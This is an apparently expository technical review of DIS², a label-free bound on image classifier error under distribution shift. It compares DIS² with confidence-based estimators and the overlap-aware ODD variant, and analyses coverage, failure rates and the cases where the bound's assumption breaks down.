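Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on public image datasets with target labels. They computed each bound without those labels, then used the labels to measure the true error. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the bound from logit critics was valid in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 14.9 percentage points on average. The most accurate competing estimate was off by 6.7 points, but it underestimated the error in 71% of cases.

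### Datasets and networks

The tests used eleven datasets, each with one source and several targets:

| Source | Targets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a re-collected test set; frost; pixelation; changed saturation | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | fog; motion blur; changed contrast; spatter | ResNet-18 |
| Camelyon17, three hospitals | a fourth hospital; a fifth hospital | DenseNet-121 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2013–2016; 2016–2018 | DenseNet-121 |
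| Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26 | for each: new subtypes of the same classes; re-collected photos; both | ResNet-18 |
| OfficeHome, product photos | art; clip art; everyday photos | ResNet-50 |
| DomainNet, photos | paintings; sketches; clip art | ResNet-50 |
| Visda, computer renderings | two sets of real images | ResNet-50 |

ResNets and DenseNets are two families of image network. Most of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The networks for Camelyon17 and for the four datasets in the fifth row did not. Those four datasets are built from ImageNet, so the pretraining data would already have included the "new" subtypes.

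Rosenfeld and Garg trained networks in five ways. One was ordinary training on labeled source images. FixMatch also trains on unlabeled target images, using the network's confident predictions as labels. BN-adapt recomputes the network's normalization statistics on target images. The other two, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, and the results below exclude them.

The table lists 32 targets, but the published coverages correspond to 90 combinations of network and target, or about 30 targets for each of the three remaining training methods.

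### The competing estimators

All four competing methods use the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its own predictions. Suppose a classifier has 10% error on the source and assigns its predicted class an average probability of 91% on source images and 83% on target images.

- **Average confidence** takes the 83% as the target accuracy, so it estimates 17% error.
- **Difference of confidences** adds the drop in confidence, 8 points, to the source error, which gives 18%.
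- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** finds the confidence level that 10% of source images fall below, matching the source error, and reports the share of target images below the same level. If that share is 22%, the estimate is 22%.
- **Confidence optimal transport (COT)** pairs the predicted probabilities on target images with labels from the source sample so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and uses the average mismatch as the estimate. The estimate rises if the classifier predicts a different mix of classes on the target than the source labels contain.

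Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in the 2022 paper where they proved when target accuracy is identifiable, so Garg was comparing the bound with his own method.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, which would make these estimates too low. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore applied *temperature scaling* first, which divides all logits by one number and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. They chose the number so that confidence matched accuracy on held-out source data, but this match is not guaranteed to hold on the target.

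### Results for ordinary and non-adversarial training

The bounds use δ = 0.01. The last column is the average amount by which a method underestimated the error, counting only the cases where it did.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average miss when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10.0% | 11.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 10.6 points | 16.7% | 12.4 points |
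| ATC | 6.7 points | 28.9% | 8.2 points |
| COT | 7.0 points | 25.5% | 8.6 points |
| DIS², feature critics | 28.1 points | 100% | none |
| DIS², logit critics | 14.9 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| DIS², logit critics, no sampling term | 8.9 points | 75.6% | 7.7 points |

These figures are from the conference paper. The June 2023 preprint has slightly different ones, including 15.0 points for logit critics, 8.3 points without the sampling term, and 30% coverage for ATC.

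An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have a coverage of about 50%. All four competitors are well below that, so they are biased towards optimism. In the table, ATC misses by 6.7 points on average overall and by 8.2 points when it is too low. It must therefore miss by only about 2.7 points when it is too high, which makes its estimates about 5 points too low on average. By the same calculation, the logit bound without its sampling term is about 5 points too high on average.

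Adding the sampling term raises the average overshoot from about 5 points to about 15. That increase is close to the 11 points suggested by comparing δ = 0.01 with δ = 0.001. The term also cuts the number of invalid bounds from 22 in 90 to one.

In each of those 22 cases, the source error plus the critic's measured discrepancy was lower than the true error. Noise in small samples can cause this even if the assumption holds, and the published averages do not show how many of the 22 cases it explains. But an average miss of 7.7 points is large for a target sample of several thousand images. In some cases, the sampling term may have kept the bound above the true error even though the critic found too little discrepancy, as in the invented example with 68 patches. A hospital with very large samples would have a much smaller sampling term and so less of this protection.

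### Why logits give a tighter bound than features

Switching from features to logits lowered the average overshoot by 13 points. The source error and the sampling term are the same for both, so the whole drop comes from the critics' discrepancies. The logit critics are a subset of the feature critics, which explains why the overshoot fell, but not why it fell so much or why the bounds stayed valid.

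Suppose one of the tumour network's features records the color of the stain, and the classifier gives it almost no weight. This feature is high on every patch from the new hospital (the target) and near zero on every patch from the old hospitals (the source). A feature critic can copy the classifier but add a large positive weight on this feature to its tumour score. It then still agrees with the classifier on source patches, but it labels every target patch a tumour, so it disagrees wherever the classifier labels a target patch healthy. If the classifier does that on 70% of target patches, the discrepancy is 70 points.

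A logit critic cannot do this, because it must produce the same output for any two patches with the same logits, and a feature that the classifier ignores does not affect the logits. It can tell the hospitals apart only to the extent that the change in stain has shifted the classifier's logits.

Rosenfeld and Garg expected the logits to be enough because earlier work had found that the features of a deep network trained by gradient descent vary mainly along a few directions, often not many more than there are classes. The logits should then contain most of the features' information about source and target, and the remaining directions mostly give the critic extra ways to disagree.

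A critic restricted to logits also misses real changes that appear only in the features. In the tests, the only invalid bound among the two full versions of DIS² came from a logit critic. At least on these datasets, one miss of 0.1 points is a small drawback for bounds that are 13 points tighter.

### Giving the competitors a safety margin

Any estimate becomes a safe bound if we add enough to it, so Rosenfeld and Garg also tested DIS²'s competitors with a margin added to their estimates. They set a desired coverage of 90%, 95% or 99%, and used ten of the eleven datasets to find the margin that each competitor needed to reach it. They then added that margin to the competitor's estimates on the eleventh dataset, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. In a second version they multiplied the estimates by a learned factor instead, which gave ATC and COT larger errors at every coverage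 level.

The results with an added margin were as follows. (The table uses the preprint's figure of 15.0 points for DIS², which the conference paper's appendix kept.)

| Method | Coverage sought | Coverage reached | Mean absolute error | Average miss when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC plus margin | 90% | 90.0% | 11.7 points | 7.2 points |
| ATC plus margin | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 points | 8.8 points |
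| ATC plus margin | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 points | 12.7 points |
| COT plus margin | 90% | 87.8% | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| COT plus margin | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 points | 6.5 points |
| COT plus margin | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 points | 4.8 points |
| DIS², δ = 0.01 | – | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 0.1 points |
| DIS², δ = 0.001 | – | 100% | 17.4 points | none |

After the adjustment, ATC and COT have a higher mean absolute error than DIS² only when the desired coverage is 99%, although Rosenfeld and Garg write in the main text that the adjustment leaves the competitors with a higher error. At 95% coverage, ATC's error equals that of DIS² and COT's is one point lower. Someone who can accept a bound that fails in one case out of ten would do better with ATC plus a margin, which has an error of 11.7 points. In their appendix, Rosenfeld and Garg similarly recommend DIS² to users who care about the worst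 tenth of shifts.

The difference is large in those worst cases. COT, at 94.4% coverage, is too low in five of the 90 cases, by an average of 6.5 points, while DIS² is too low in one, by 0.1 points. A fixed margin meant to remove the last few failures has to be large. The ten datasets supply fewer than 90 cases, so a single miss is more than 1% of them, and a margin for 99% coverage has to be as large as the worst miss. For ATC, this adds roughly 35 points to every estimate, and the estimates are still too low in two of the 90 cases.

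Learning the margin also requires labeled target data from other shifts, which DIS² does not need. The margin is the same for every classifier, whereas the critic's discrepancy can vary between classifiers.

Rosenfeld and Garg add that the two kinds of method fail for different reasons. If ATC is unsuited to a shift, it will be wrong however many images the user collects. They attribute the failures of DIS² to unlucky samples, which would affect different shifts if someone repeated the experiment. This is correct if the assumption holds on every shift, but where it fails, the bound will also be too low however many images there are. A single miss of 0.1 points is too little evidence to tell whether the cause was an unlucky sample or a failure of the assumption.

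### What 90 related cases can show about a 1% failure rate

With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows a failure rate of up to 1% if the assumption holds. In 90 cases that would be 0.9 failures on average, and the logit critics had one. But 90 cases are too few to pin down such a small rate, even if we treat them as independent:

- One failure in 90 rules out only rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. No failures in 90, which is the record of the feature critics, rules out rates above about 3.3%.
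- It would take four failures to show that the rate is higher than 1%. A method that really failed 3% of the time would produce four or more in fewer than a third of such experiments.
- To show that the rate is *below* 1%, one would need about 300 cases without a failure.

The cases are also far from independent. Each target appears about three times, with networks that share an architecture and the same labeled training images. Twelve of the 32 targets come from the four ImageNet-based datasets. If we count each target once, one failure in 30 rules out only failure rates above about 15%.

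Rosenfeld and Garg also varied δ between 0 and 0.2, and the share of invalid bounds was at or below δ throughout. This check reused the same 90 cases, so it adds less evidence than new cases would. Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments and found that the share of invalid bounds exceeded δ when δ was small.

More cases of the same kind would not settle the matter for a particular hospital either. Researchers chose these shifts because they were available, had labels, and made good benchmarks, so they are not a random sample of the shifts that classifiers meet in use. A failure rate measured on them applies to benchmarks of this type, and a hospital has to judge for itself how much its own shift resembles them.

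A little over a fifth of the shifts had fewer than 500 target images, which puts the sampling term above 6.8 points at δ = 0.01, however large the source sample. For the smallest sets, which have 68 images, the term is at least 18 points. A large sampling term makes DIS² look less accurate than it would be for a user with plenty of unlabeled images, but it also makes the bound more likely to hold. Dropping these shifts would probably improve the mean absolute error and make the coverage a stricter test. The true error is also uncertain for the smallest sets, because 68 labels can estimate an error rate of around 30% only to within about 11 points either way.

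### What the tests left out

All eleven datasets consist of images, and the largest networks are ResNet-50s, which are small by current standards. The study didn't include text, tabular data, or the large pretrained models that users now adapt to many tasks. Linear critics may behave differently on the features of such models, whose training data is far more varied than any single source distribution.

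The study also covered only overall error. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy can approach 100% on imbalanced data even if a model assigns every case to the majority class. At a hospital where tumours are rare, a classifier that misses most of them could still have a low, valid DIS² bound. Li and colleagues estimate separate figures for each class, including sensitivity, the share of actual tumours that the classifier finds.

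Mishra and Liu repeated the comparison in 2025, leaving out Camelyon17 and adding one text dataset. They obtained nearly the same results for DIS² with logit critics, with a mean absolute error of 15.3 points and 98.9% coverage. Without the sampling term, coverage was 68.1%, compared with 75.6% in the original tests, and the error was 10.0 points, compared with 8.9. The replication suggests that the main result does not depend on one lucky set of training runs. It provides little evidence about new kinds of shift, because nearly all the data were the same.

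Several other recent evaluations leave out DIS². *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares twelve label-free measures, including ATC, difference of confidences and COT, by how closely they track accuracy across many test sets. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) covers tabular data, with 292 shifts created by splitting three datasets on one feature at a time, plus natural shifts between US states and years. It compares only methods that reweight the source data to resemble the target. Its models are ensembles of decision trees, which have no hidden layer to supply features for a linear critic. One direction it suggests for future work is to use discrepancy bounds for one specific model, as DIS² does, instead of for the worst case over a class.

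*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained model as a check on the classifier, not as the model under test. The classifiers are still mostly ResNets and DenseNets. The paper's method has a mean absolute error of 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the best competitor, a variant of COT. The paper scores methods only by mean absolute error, so its results do not show how often the estimates are too low.

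## Is the bound too pessimistic where old and new data overlap?

Mishra and Liu attribute part of the bound's pessimism to inputs that can occur in both source and target. The training loss rewards the critic for agreeing with ĥ on such an input in the source sample and for disagreeing on it in the target sample. They argue that this conflict makes training unstable and leads the critic to disagree with ĥ more than necessary. Their alternative, the *overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy* (ODD), discourages the critic from disagreeing with ĥ in the overlap.

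### Splitting the discrepancy in two

An input belongs to the overlap if its probability density exceeds some threshold α in both source and target. The threshold has to be above zero, because distributions such as the normal have some density everywhere and would otherwise overlap completely. Every disagreement between two models is either inside or outside this region, so the discrepancy splits exactly:

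Δ(ĥ, h′) = Δ_out(ĥ, h′) + Δ_in(ĥ, h′)

Δ_out, called ODD, is the share of all target inputs that lie outside the overlap and on which the models disagree, minus the same share for the source. Δ_in is the corresponding difference inside the overlap.

Suppose tumour patches come in three shades, and α is 5%, so that dark and pale patches are in the overlap and very pale ones are not:

| Shade | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate of ĥ | Points added to source error | Points added to target error |
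|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 70% | 30% | 2% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Pale | 28% | 40% | 15% | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Very pale | 2% | 30% | 100% | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **7.6** | **36.6** |

If critics can treat each shade separately, the critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with ĥ on both pale and very pale patches. It gains 12 points on the pale patches and 28 on the very pale ones, so the DIS² bound is 7.6 + 40 = 47.6%, ignoring sampling error. A critic that agrees with ĥ throughout the overlap gains only the 28 points, which gives a bound of 7.6 + 28 = 35.6%.

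### Deriving the ODD bound

Mishra and Liu need two assumptions about the true labeling:

- Inside the overlap, the errors of ĥ make up no larger a share of the target than of the source: Δ_in(ĥ, y*) ≤ 0.
- Outside the overlap, the true labeling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's: Δ_out(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ_out(ĥ, h′).

The bound follows from the exact identity for the target error:

ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, y*) + Δ_in(ĥ, y*)

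ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, y*)

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, h′)

The second line uses the overlap assumption, and the third uses the assumption about the critic. For finite samples, the sampling term is the same as for DIS² because each data point's contribution has the same range. This holds only if the overlap region is chosen without looking at the points used to compute the bound.

Mishra and Liu's own proof differs from this one and has a gap. It starts from the DIS² inequality for the critic, splits the *critic's* discrepancy, and drops the part inside the overlap by citing the overlap assumption. But that assumption concerns y*, and a critic can have a positive discrepancy in the overlap, as the first critic in the example does. The theorem is still correct, because the three lines above prove it. Those lines also avoid the ideal joint error λ, which Mishra and Liu's proof sets to zero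 even though a shared labeling can lie outside the critic class.

If the critic agrees with ĥ everywhere in the overlap, its Δ_out equals its full Δ. The two ODD assumptions then imply the restricted critic class assumption for that critic, so ODD does not relax the DIS² assumption. ODD applies the same kind of inequality to a critic with a smaller discrepancy, which makes the inequality harder for the true labels to satisfy.

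### Is the overlap assumption reasonable?

Mishra and Liu justify the assumption by saying that ĥ has learned from plenty of source data in the overlap, so there is no reason for it to do worse on target data there. If the source and target share a labeling, ĥ is equally right or wrong on a given input in both. But the assumption compares shares of the whole distribution, which also depend on how common each input is.

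In the example, the assumption is false even though ĥ has the same error rate on pale patches at the old and new hospitals. Pale patches are more common at the new hospital, so errors in the overlap contribute 5.6 points to the source error and 6.6 points to the target error. The ODD bound of 35.6% is therefore one point below the true error of 36.6%. The assumption would hold if the error rate on pale patches were at most about 3.3 times the rate on dark ones. Classifiers tend to make more errors on kinds of input that were rare in training, and these often become more common in the target. The threshold α gives little protection because it sets a minimum for each density but doesn't limit their ratio.

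The source labels could make this assumption unnecessary. We can estimate the target error inside the overlap by reweighting the labeled source errors. Multiplying the 4.2 points for pale patches by 40/28 gives the correct 6.0. Reweighting requires an accurate density ratio, which is hard to get for images, but ODD already relies on a model that estimates something very similar.

### Weighting target points with a domain classifier

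Mishra and Liu train a *domain classifier* to tell source points from target points, using equal numbers of each. When training the critic, they multiply the disagreement loss on each target point by the domain classifier's predicted probability that the point came from the target, so points that could easily have come from the source count for less. Ideally, they would instead estimate both densities and choose the smallest α for which the overlap assumption holds on held-out data, but density estimation is difficult for high-dimensional data, and checking the assumption requires target labels.

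If those probabilities are accurate, the weight is p_T/(p_S + p_T). In the example, it is 0.30 for dark patches, 0.59 for pale ones and 0.94 for very pale ones. On pale patches, the weight reduces the push towards disagreement from 40 to 23.5. This is less than the push of 28 towards agreement, so the critic agrees. More generally, with two classes and an unrestricted critic, the critic disagrees where the source-to-target density ratio is below a threshold. The weights lower that threshold from 1 to about 0.62, and the ratio for pale patches, 0.70, is above it.

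Source points keep their full weight during training, even in the overlap. The definition of ODD ignores source disagreement there, but if training ignored it too, the critic would have no reason to agree with ĥ in that region. In practice, weighting the source points as well only changed the bound's average error from 12.2 to 12.4 points.

The domain classifier is a small network that takes the same features or logits as the critic. On held-out data from a few of the datasets, Mishra and Liu's version told source from target with 71% accuracy on average, where 50% would mean complete overlap. So the distributions overlap a good deal in the network's representation, even if no photograph could have come from both. The classifier's probabilities were off by 15 points on average. The bound's average error stayed between 12.2 and 12.8 points as the size of the domain classifier varied.

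A domain classifier that memorises its training points produces weights that approach 1, and the method reduces to DIS². If the classifier is too simple to detect a real difference between the old and new data, every weight is near one half, the critic agrees too often, and the bound may be too low.

### Four thousand synthetic datasets

Mishra and Liu generated 4,000 datasets of points in a plane to see what happens as the overlap grows. The source and target were normal distributions, and an overlap factor between 0 and 1 moved the target's centre towards the source's. A winding, slightly noisy boundary separated two classes. Each distribution supplied about 2,000 points for training and 1,250 for validation. The classifier, the critic and the domain classifier were small three-layer networks, so these critics were not linear.

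As the overlap factor rose, the ODD bound became steadily tighter than the DIS² bound. The DIS² critics began to disagree with ĥ on source points and still disagreed on many target points, while the ODD critics kept agreeing on the source. The true labeling's discrepancy inside the overlap stayed close to zero, which supports the overlap assumption, at least for these datasets. These results are averages within 20 bands of overlap, so they don't show how many individual bounds were too low.

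One measurement does not fit the explanation well. For both kinds of critic, the full discrepancy and the part outside the overlap differed by less than 0.01%. Disagreement inside the overlap must therefore have cancelled almost completely between source and target, adding nearly nothing to either bound. The extra pessimism of DIS² came from points *outside* the overlap. Perhaps a small network that has to agree with ĥ in the overlap cannot switch to disagreeing right next to it, so the weights restrain it on neighbouring points as well. (A high α would also produce such a small difference, because it leaves few points in the overlap.)

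### Results on real data

Mishra and Liu tested ODD alongside DIS² when they repeated the original tests. The published coverages correspond to 91 cases for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average miss when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², feature critics | 28.4 points | 100% | none |
| ODD, feature critics | 25.4 points | 98.9% | 3.1 points |
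| DIS², logit critics | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 1.7 points |
| ODD, logit critics | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 2.9 points |
| DIS², logit critics, no sampling term | 10.0 points | 68.1% | 7.8 points |
| ODD, logit critics, no sampling term | 9.4 points | 49.5% | 8.0 points |

With logit critics, ODD cut the mean absolute error from 15.25 to 11.9 points but raised the number of invalid bounds from one to six. The improvement was largest where the classifier was accurate on the target, and small where it was not. When both bounds were valid, the ODD bound was about 4 points lower on average than the DIS² bound. When only the DIS² bound was valid, the ODD bound was about 8 points lower, even though the DIS² bound was already closest to the true error in those cases.

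Six failures in 91 cases is a rate of 6.6%, but the theorem allows only 1% at δ = 0.01. If the cases were independent and the assumptions true, six or more failures would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The cases are related, which weakens this calculation, but the most likely explanation is that the assumptions were false for some of them. Mishra and Liu say that ODD slightly exceeds the allowed failure rate for a small range of δ, and suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

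ODD depends on the sampling term. In the rows without it, the bound was too low in 46 of the 91 cases, about as often as an unbiased estimate would be.

A simpler way to tighten the bound is to accept a higher δ. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the sampling term by 29%. If that term averages about 11 points, as in the original tests, the bound falls by about 3 points, roughly what ODD achieves. The user then knows that the guarantee allows a 10% failure rate, whereas ODD was supposed to fail at most 1% of the time and failed more often than that. However, ODD's error is lower than the 14.0 points that COT plus a learned margin had at about the same coverage, and ODD needs no labeled target data.

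For networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, ODD lowered the logit bound's mean absolute error from 8.8 to 7.4 points and its coverage from 75.0% to 73.3%. After such training, the domain classifier's estimate of the overlap is large even if the network has lost information needed on the target.

### Toxic comments

CivilComments, the one text dataset in the comparison, consists of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. Mishra and Liu put comments carrying the dataset's "black" identity label in the target and all others in the source, and balanced the two classes. The classifier was a linear model on features from BERT, a pretrained language model. It was about 75% accurate on the source and 65% on the target. DIS² guaranteed target accuracy of at least 58%, and ODD at least 63%. Both bounds were valid, and ODD's was much closer to the actual accuracy.

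The margin was smaller than it looks. The classifier's error rose 10 points, from 25% to 35%. With about 9,000 validation comments from each distribution, the sampling term is 3.6 points, and it would be larger with smaller samples. Subtracting the source error and the sampling term from the two bounds leaves a discrepancy of about 13 points for the DIS² critic and 8 for the ODD critic. On these rounded figures, the ODD critic's discrepancy was smaller than the true labeling's 10 points, and the ODD bound held only because of the sampling term.

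### Does the objective really conflict with itself?

Marchant and colleagues instead take the reported instability as a sign that the surrogate losses are unsuitable. By the density-ratio rule, the exact objective has a definite best answer wherever the two densities differ, and where they are equal, the choice of answer does not affect the bound. Any training instability in the overlap should therefore come from the surrogate or the search rather than the objective.

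This is right about the objective, but the flaw that Marchant and colleagues found in the surrogate does not explain the excess disagreement. That flaw makes the critic agree with ĥ too often. It also appears only with three or more classes, and the synthetic datasets and CivilComments have two.

A simpler explanation is that the DIS² critics in those experiments worked as intended. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics to reach a large discrepancy, and these critics reached larger discrepancies than the ODD critics did. Their disagreement was excessive only relative to the true labels, and nobody can know that in advance without assuming something about those labels. ODD is best understood as adding such an assumption, which is why its bounds are tighter.

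The complement loss finds more damaging critics, which loosens the bound and makes it fail less often. ODD has the opposite effect because it rules out some damaging critics as implausible. With ten classes, accurate ODD weights would lower the logistic loss's threshold for disagreement from a density ratio of 0.56 to 0.40, further from the exact optimum of 1. Neither paper tests the complement loss with ODD's weights, although they could be combined. For the two-class tumour classifier, the loss hardly matters, so the only real choice is whether to accept the overlap assumption.

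## Where has the assumption failed?

DIS² has also given bounds below the true error, mostly for networks trained to make source and target data look alike. Once target labels are available, comparing critics helps to find the cause. If another critic from the same class gives a valid bound on the same samples, training failed to find a suitable critic. If only a richer class contains such a critic, the original class was too restricted. Unlucky samples should make the bound fail in at most a fraction δ of cases, so a clearly higher failure rate means that the assumption was false in some of them.

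### Networks trained to hide the shift

The two domain-adversarial methods in the original tests, DANN and CDAN, train a network against a second model, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish source images from target images by their features. The network learns to classify source images correctly and to make the discriminator fail. This is meant to make a rule that works on source features also work on target features.

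Rosenfeld and Garg point out that we can turn any critic into a discriminator. We guess "source" wherever the critic h′ agrees with ĥ and "target" wherever it disagrees. On an even mixture of source and target images, this guess is right with probability

½ · (1 − ε_S(ĥ, h′)) + ½ · ε_T(ĥ, h′) = (1 + Δ(ĥ, h′)) / 2

A critic with a discrepancy of 22 points therefore gives a discriminator that is right 61% of the time. If no discriminator of this kind is right more than 55% of the time, no critic has a discrepancy above 10 points. The regions where two linear models disagree are more complicated than a single linear cut, but the neural networks that DANN and CDAN use as discriminators can represent many such regions. Training that keeps the discriminator's accuracy near chance thus keeps the critics' discrepancies low, whether or not the network's target error is low.

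An extreme case shows how far apart the two can get. Suppose half the patches at the old hospitals are tumours, and the network maps all source tumours to one point in feature space and all healthy source patches to another. It makes no source errors. Half the patches at the new hospital are tumours too, but the network may send some of them to the wrong point:

| Target patches at the wrong point | Share of target at the tumour point | Best discriminator | Best critic's discrepancy | Bound | True error |
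|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| Half the tumours | 25% | 62.5% | 25 points | 25% | 25% |
| Half the tumours and half the healthy patches | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% | 50% |

A critic has to give the same answer for every patch at a given point, so its disagreement with ĥ depends only on how many patches land at each point. If only tumour patches are mapped to the wrong point, more patches land at the healthy point, and a critic that disagrees with ĥ there has a positive discrepancy. If equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches are mapped to the wrong point, the counts stay the same, so source and target look identical in feature space and every critic has a discrepancy of zero. With 5,000 held-out patches from each distribution, the bound would then be only the 4.8-point sampling term, even though the classifier is wrong on half its patches.

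Domain-adversarial training discourages the one-way error because a discriminator can detect it, but it does not discourage the two-way error, which leaves the discriminator at chance and fits all the source labels. The critic class causes the failure here. No function of these features can get more than half the target right, so more images or a better loss would not help. The ideal joint error λ is 50 points, which is exactly the best critic's shortfall.

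If the hospitals differ in how common tumours are, matching the features perfectly forces errors. Suppose tumours make up half the source patches but only 10% of the target patches. For the features to match, half the target patches must land at the tumour point. At least 40% of all target patches are then healthy ones that the network classifies as tumours, even though every critic's discrepancy is zero.

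Real training does not match the features this well. The original tests included 60 cases with DANN or CDAN, judging by the published coverages:

| Method | Coverage, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial training | Average miss when too low, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², feature critics | 100% | 100% | none |
| DIS², logit critics | 98.9% | 75.0% | 4.8 points |
| DIS², logit critics, no sampling term | 75.6% | 43.3% | 8.9 points |
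| COT | 25.5% | 16.7% | 9.5 points |
| ATC | 28.9% | 13.3% | 9.7 points |

With logit critics, 15 of the 60 bounds were too low. The theorem allows 0.6 on average at δ = 0.01, so unlucky samples can't explain the failures. Across all five training methods, 16 of 150 logit bounds failed, or about 11%. The abstract describes the condition as one that "holds in practice effectively 100% of the time", and a footnote adds that the few violations occur only for a specific type of learned representation. Whether the 100% figure is reliable therefore depends on how the network was trained. As Rosenfeld and Garg say, the bounds that failed were still off by less than the competing estimates.

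The averages also show that the assumption fails for these networks more often than the coverage suggests. Mean absolute error, coverage and average miss together imply that the source error plus the logit critic's discrepancy is about 4 points below the true error on average. For the other training methods, it is about 5 points above. Sampling noise should roughly average out over this many cases, so the logit critics typically had a smaller discrepancy than the true labels did. A sampling term of about 11 points kept most of the bounds valid. With very large samples, that term would be much smaller, and coverage could fall towards the 43% in the table.

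Mishra and Liu's rerun with logit critics gave the same 75.0% coverage and an average miss of 5.0 points. Without the sampling term, coverage for these networks was only 28.3%.

Feature critics gave valid bounds in all 60 cases across both studies. The networks had therefore not removed every difference between source and target from their features, and linear critics could still use the differences that remained. The logits are functions of the features, so they may keep only part of those differences. Domain-adversarial training reduced the average amount by which the feature critics' bounds exceeded the true error from 28 points to 19, but these bounds stayed valid because they had a larger margin to begin with than the logit critics' bounds. If the 60 cases were independent, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

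The number of failures also depends on the loss used to train the critic. In the replication, Marchant and colleagues counted 13 bounds that were too low after domain-adversarial training when they used Rosenfeld and Garg's logistic loss, and 6 when they used their own complement loss. If their 130 combinations of shift and network are spread evenly over the five training methods, 52 are domain-adversarial, and 13 failures again give a coverage of 75%. Both losses were used to train critics from the same class, so in at least 7 of the 13 cases the class contained a critic good enough for a valid bound, but training with the logistic loss did not find it. Rosenfeld and Garg's explanation, that the features contain too little for critics to use, can at most partly explain those cases.

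None of these tests includes networks trained with the disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues. Such networks would threaten the assumption even more directly, because their training works against the critic itself, whereas DANN and CDAN work against it only through a discriminator.

### Critics with too few inputs

Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to tighten the bound by limiting the critics to a network's top *principal components*, the directions along which its features vary most. When they kept too few components, a large fraction of the bounds became invalid. The smallest class used the top 1/128 of the components, which leaves four numbers per image for a network with 512 features. On one shift they examined in detail, the bound became invalid only with this smallest class.

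The smaller critic class is the most likely cause of the failure, because the deployed networks and the loss stayed the same and critics that used all the features had given valid bounds. Training may also have contributed. The critics learned more slowly and less steadily as components were removed, so some may have stopped short of the best critic in their class.

The choice of directions matters as well as their number. A logit critic can always copy ĥ exactly, because ĥ predicts the class with the highest logit. But the directions of greatest variation may reflect brightness or staining, and a critic limited to four of them may be unable to reproduce ĥ's predictions on source images. If its closest match still disagrees with ĥ on 15% of the source, it has to disagree on at least 37% of the target to reach a discrepancy of 22 points. A critic that matches ĥ perfectly on the source needs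 only 22%.

This matters for the tumour classifier, which has only two logits. Its logit critics have fewer inputs than the most restricted critics in this experiment, though the inputs are better chosen. Camelyon17 was the only two-class dataset in the original tests and accounted for at most six of the 90 cases without domain-adversarial training. The 98.9% coverage of logit critics is therefore weak evidence about two-class problems, and a hospital has more reason than most users to compute the bound from the features too.

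### Ordinary networks on ordinary shifts

For networks trained in other ways, the results appear to conflict on whether the failure rate stays within δ. Rosenfeld and Garg found it at or below δ for all the values they tried, although one failure in 90 (1.1%) is just above the 1% allowed at δ = 0.01. Mishra and Liu found that the failure rate for DIS² was within δ at most values of δ. Marchant and colleagues found failure rates above δ when δ was small, with both the logistic and the complement loss.

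This check is most demanding when δ is small. Dropping the sampling term is the same as setting δ = 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. In the original tests, 24% of the logit bounds were too low without that term, but a guarantee with δ = 1 allows all of them to be too low. At large δ, a method can therefore stay well within the allowed failure rate even if its critics often achieve too little disagreement discrepancy.

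Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 cuts the allowed failure rate by a factor of 20 but makes the sampling term only 1.7 times as large. If the critic's discrepancy is 10 points too small and the sampling term is 5 points, the bound will fail on most samples at either value of δ. Failure rates above δ at small δ are what we would expect if the assumption is false on some shifts by more than the sampling term.

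However, the studies may not have counted the same networks. The 2023 failure rates exclude domain-adversarial training. Marchant and colleagues present theirs alongside results for all 130 combinations, including the domain-adversarial ones, and don't mention excluding any. If the 13 and 6 domain-adversarial failures are in the count, they alone put the failure rates at 10% for the logistic loss and 4.6% for the complement loss. That would produce the reported excess at δ = 0.01 even if no other network failed. So the replication is weaker evidence against the 2023 finding than it first appears.

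The results for individual shifts are easier to interpret. Marchant and colleagues list 17 shifts for networks with ordinary training, all with critics on the logits. The logistic loss gave a valid bound on every one. The complement loss failed once, and the Detectron loss failed five times and exactly equalled the true error once. These are three of the shifts on which at least one loss failed:

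| Shift | True error | Detectron loss | Logistic loss | Complement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity13, new subtypes | 46.5% | 34.7% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Entity30, new subtypes | 64.8% | 53.0% | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Nonliving26, new subtypes | 64.3% | 60.6% | 80.5% | 85.4% |

The other two Detectron failures were on new subtypes in Living17 and on pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs. In all five cases, training with the logistic loss produced a critic in the same class that gave a valid bound, so the failures were due to training. The theory predicts such failures for the Detectron loss because, with many classes, this loss leads the critic to disagree only on inputs that are far more common in the target than in the source.

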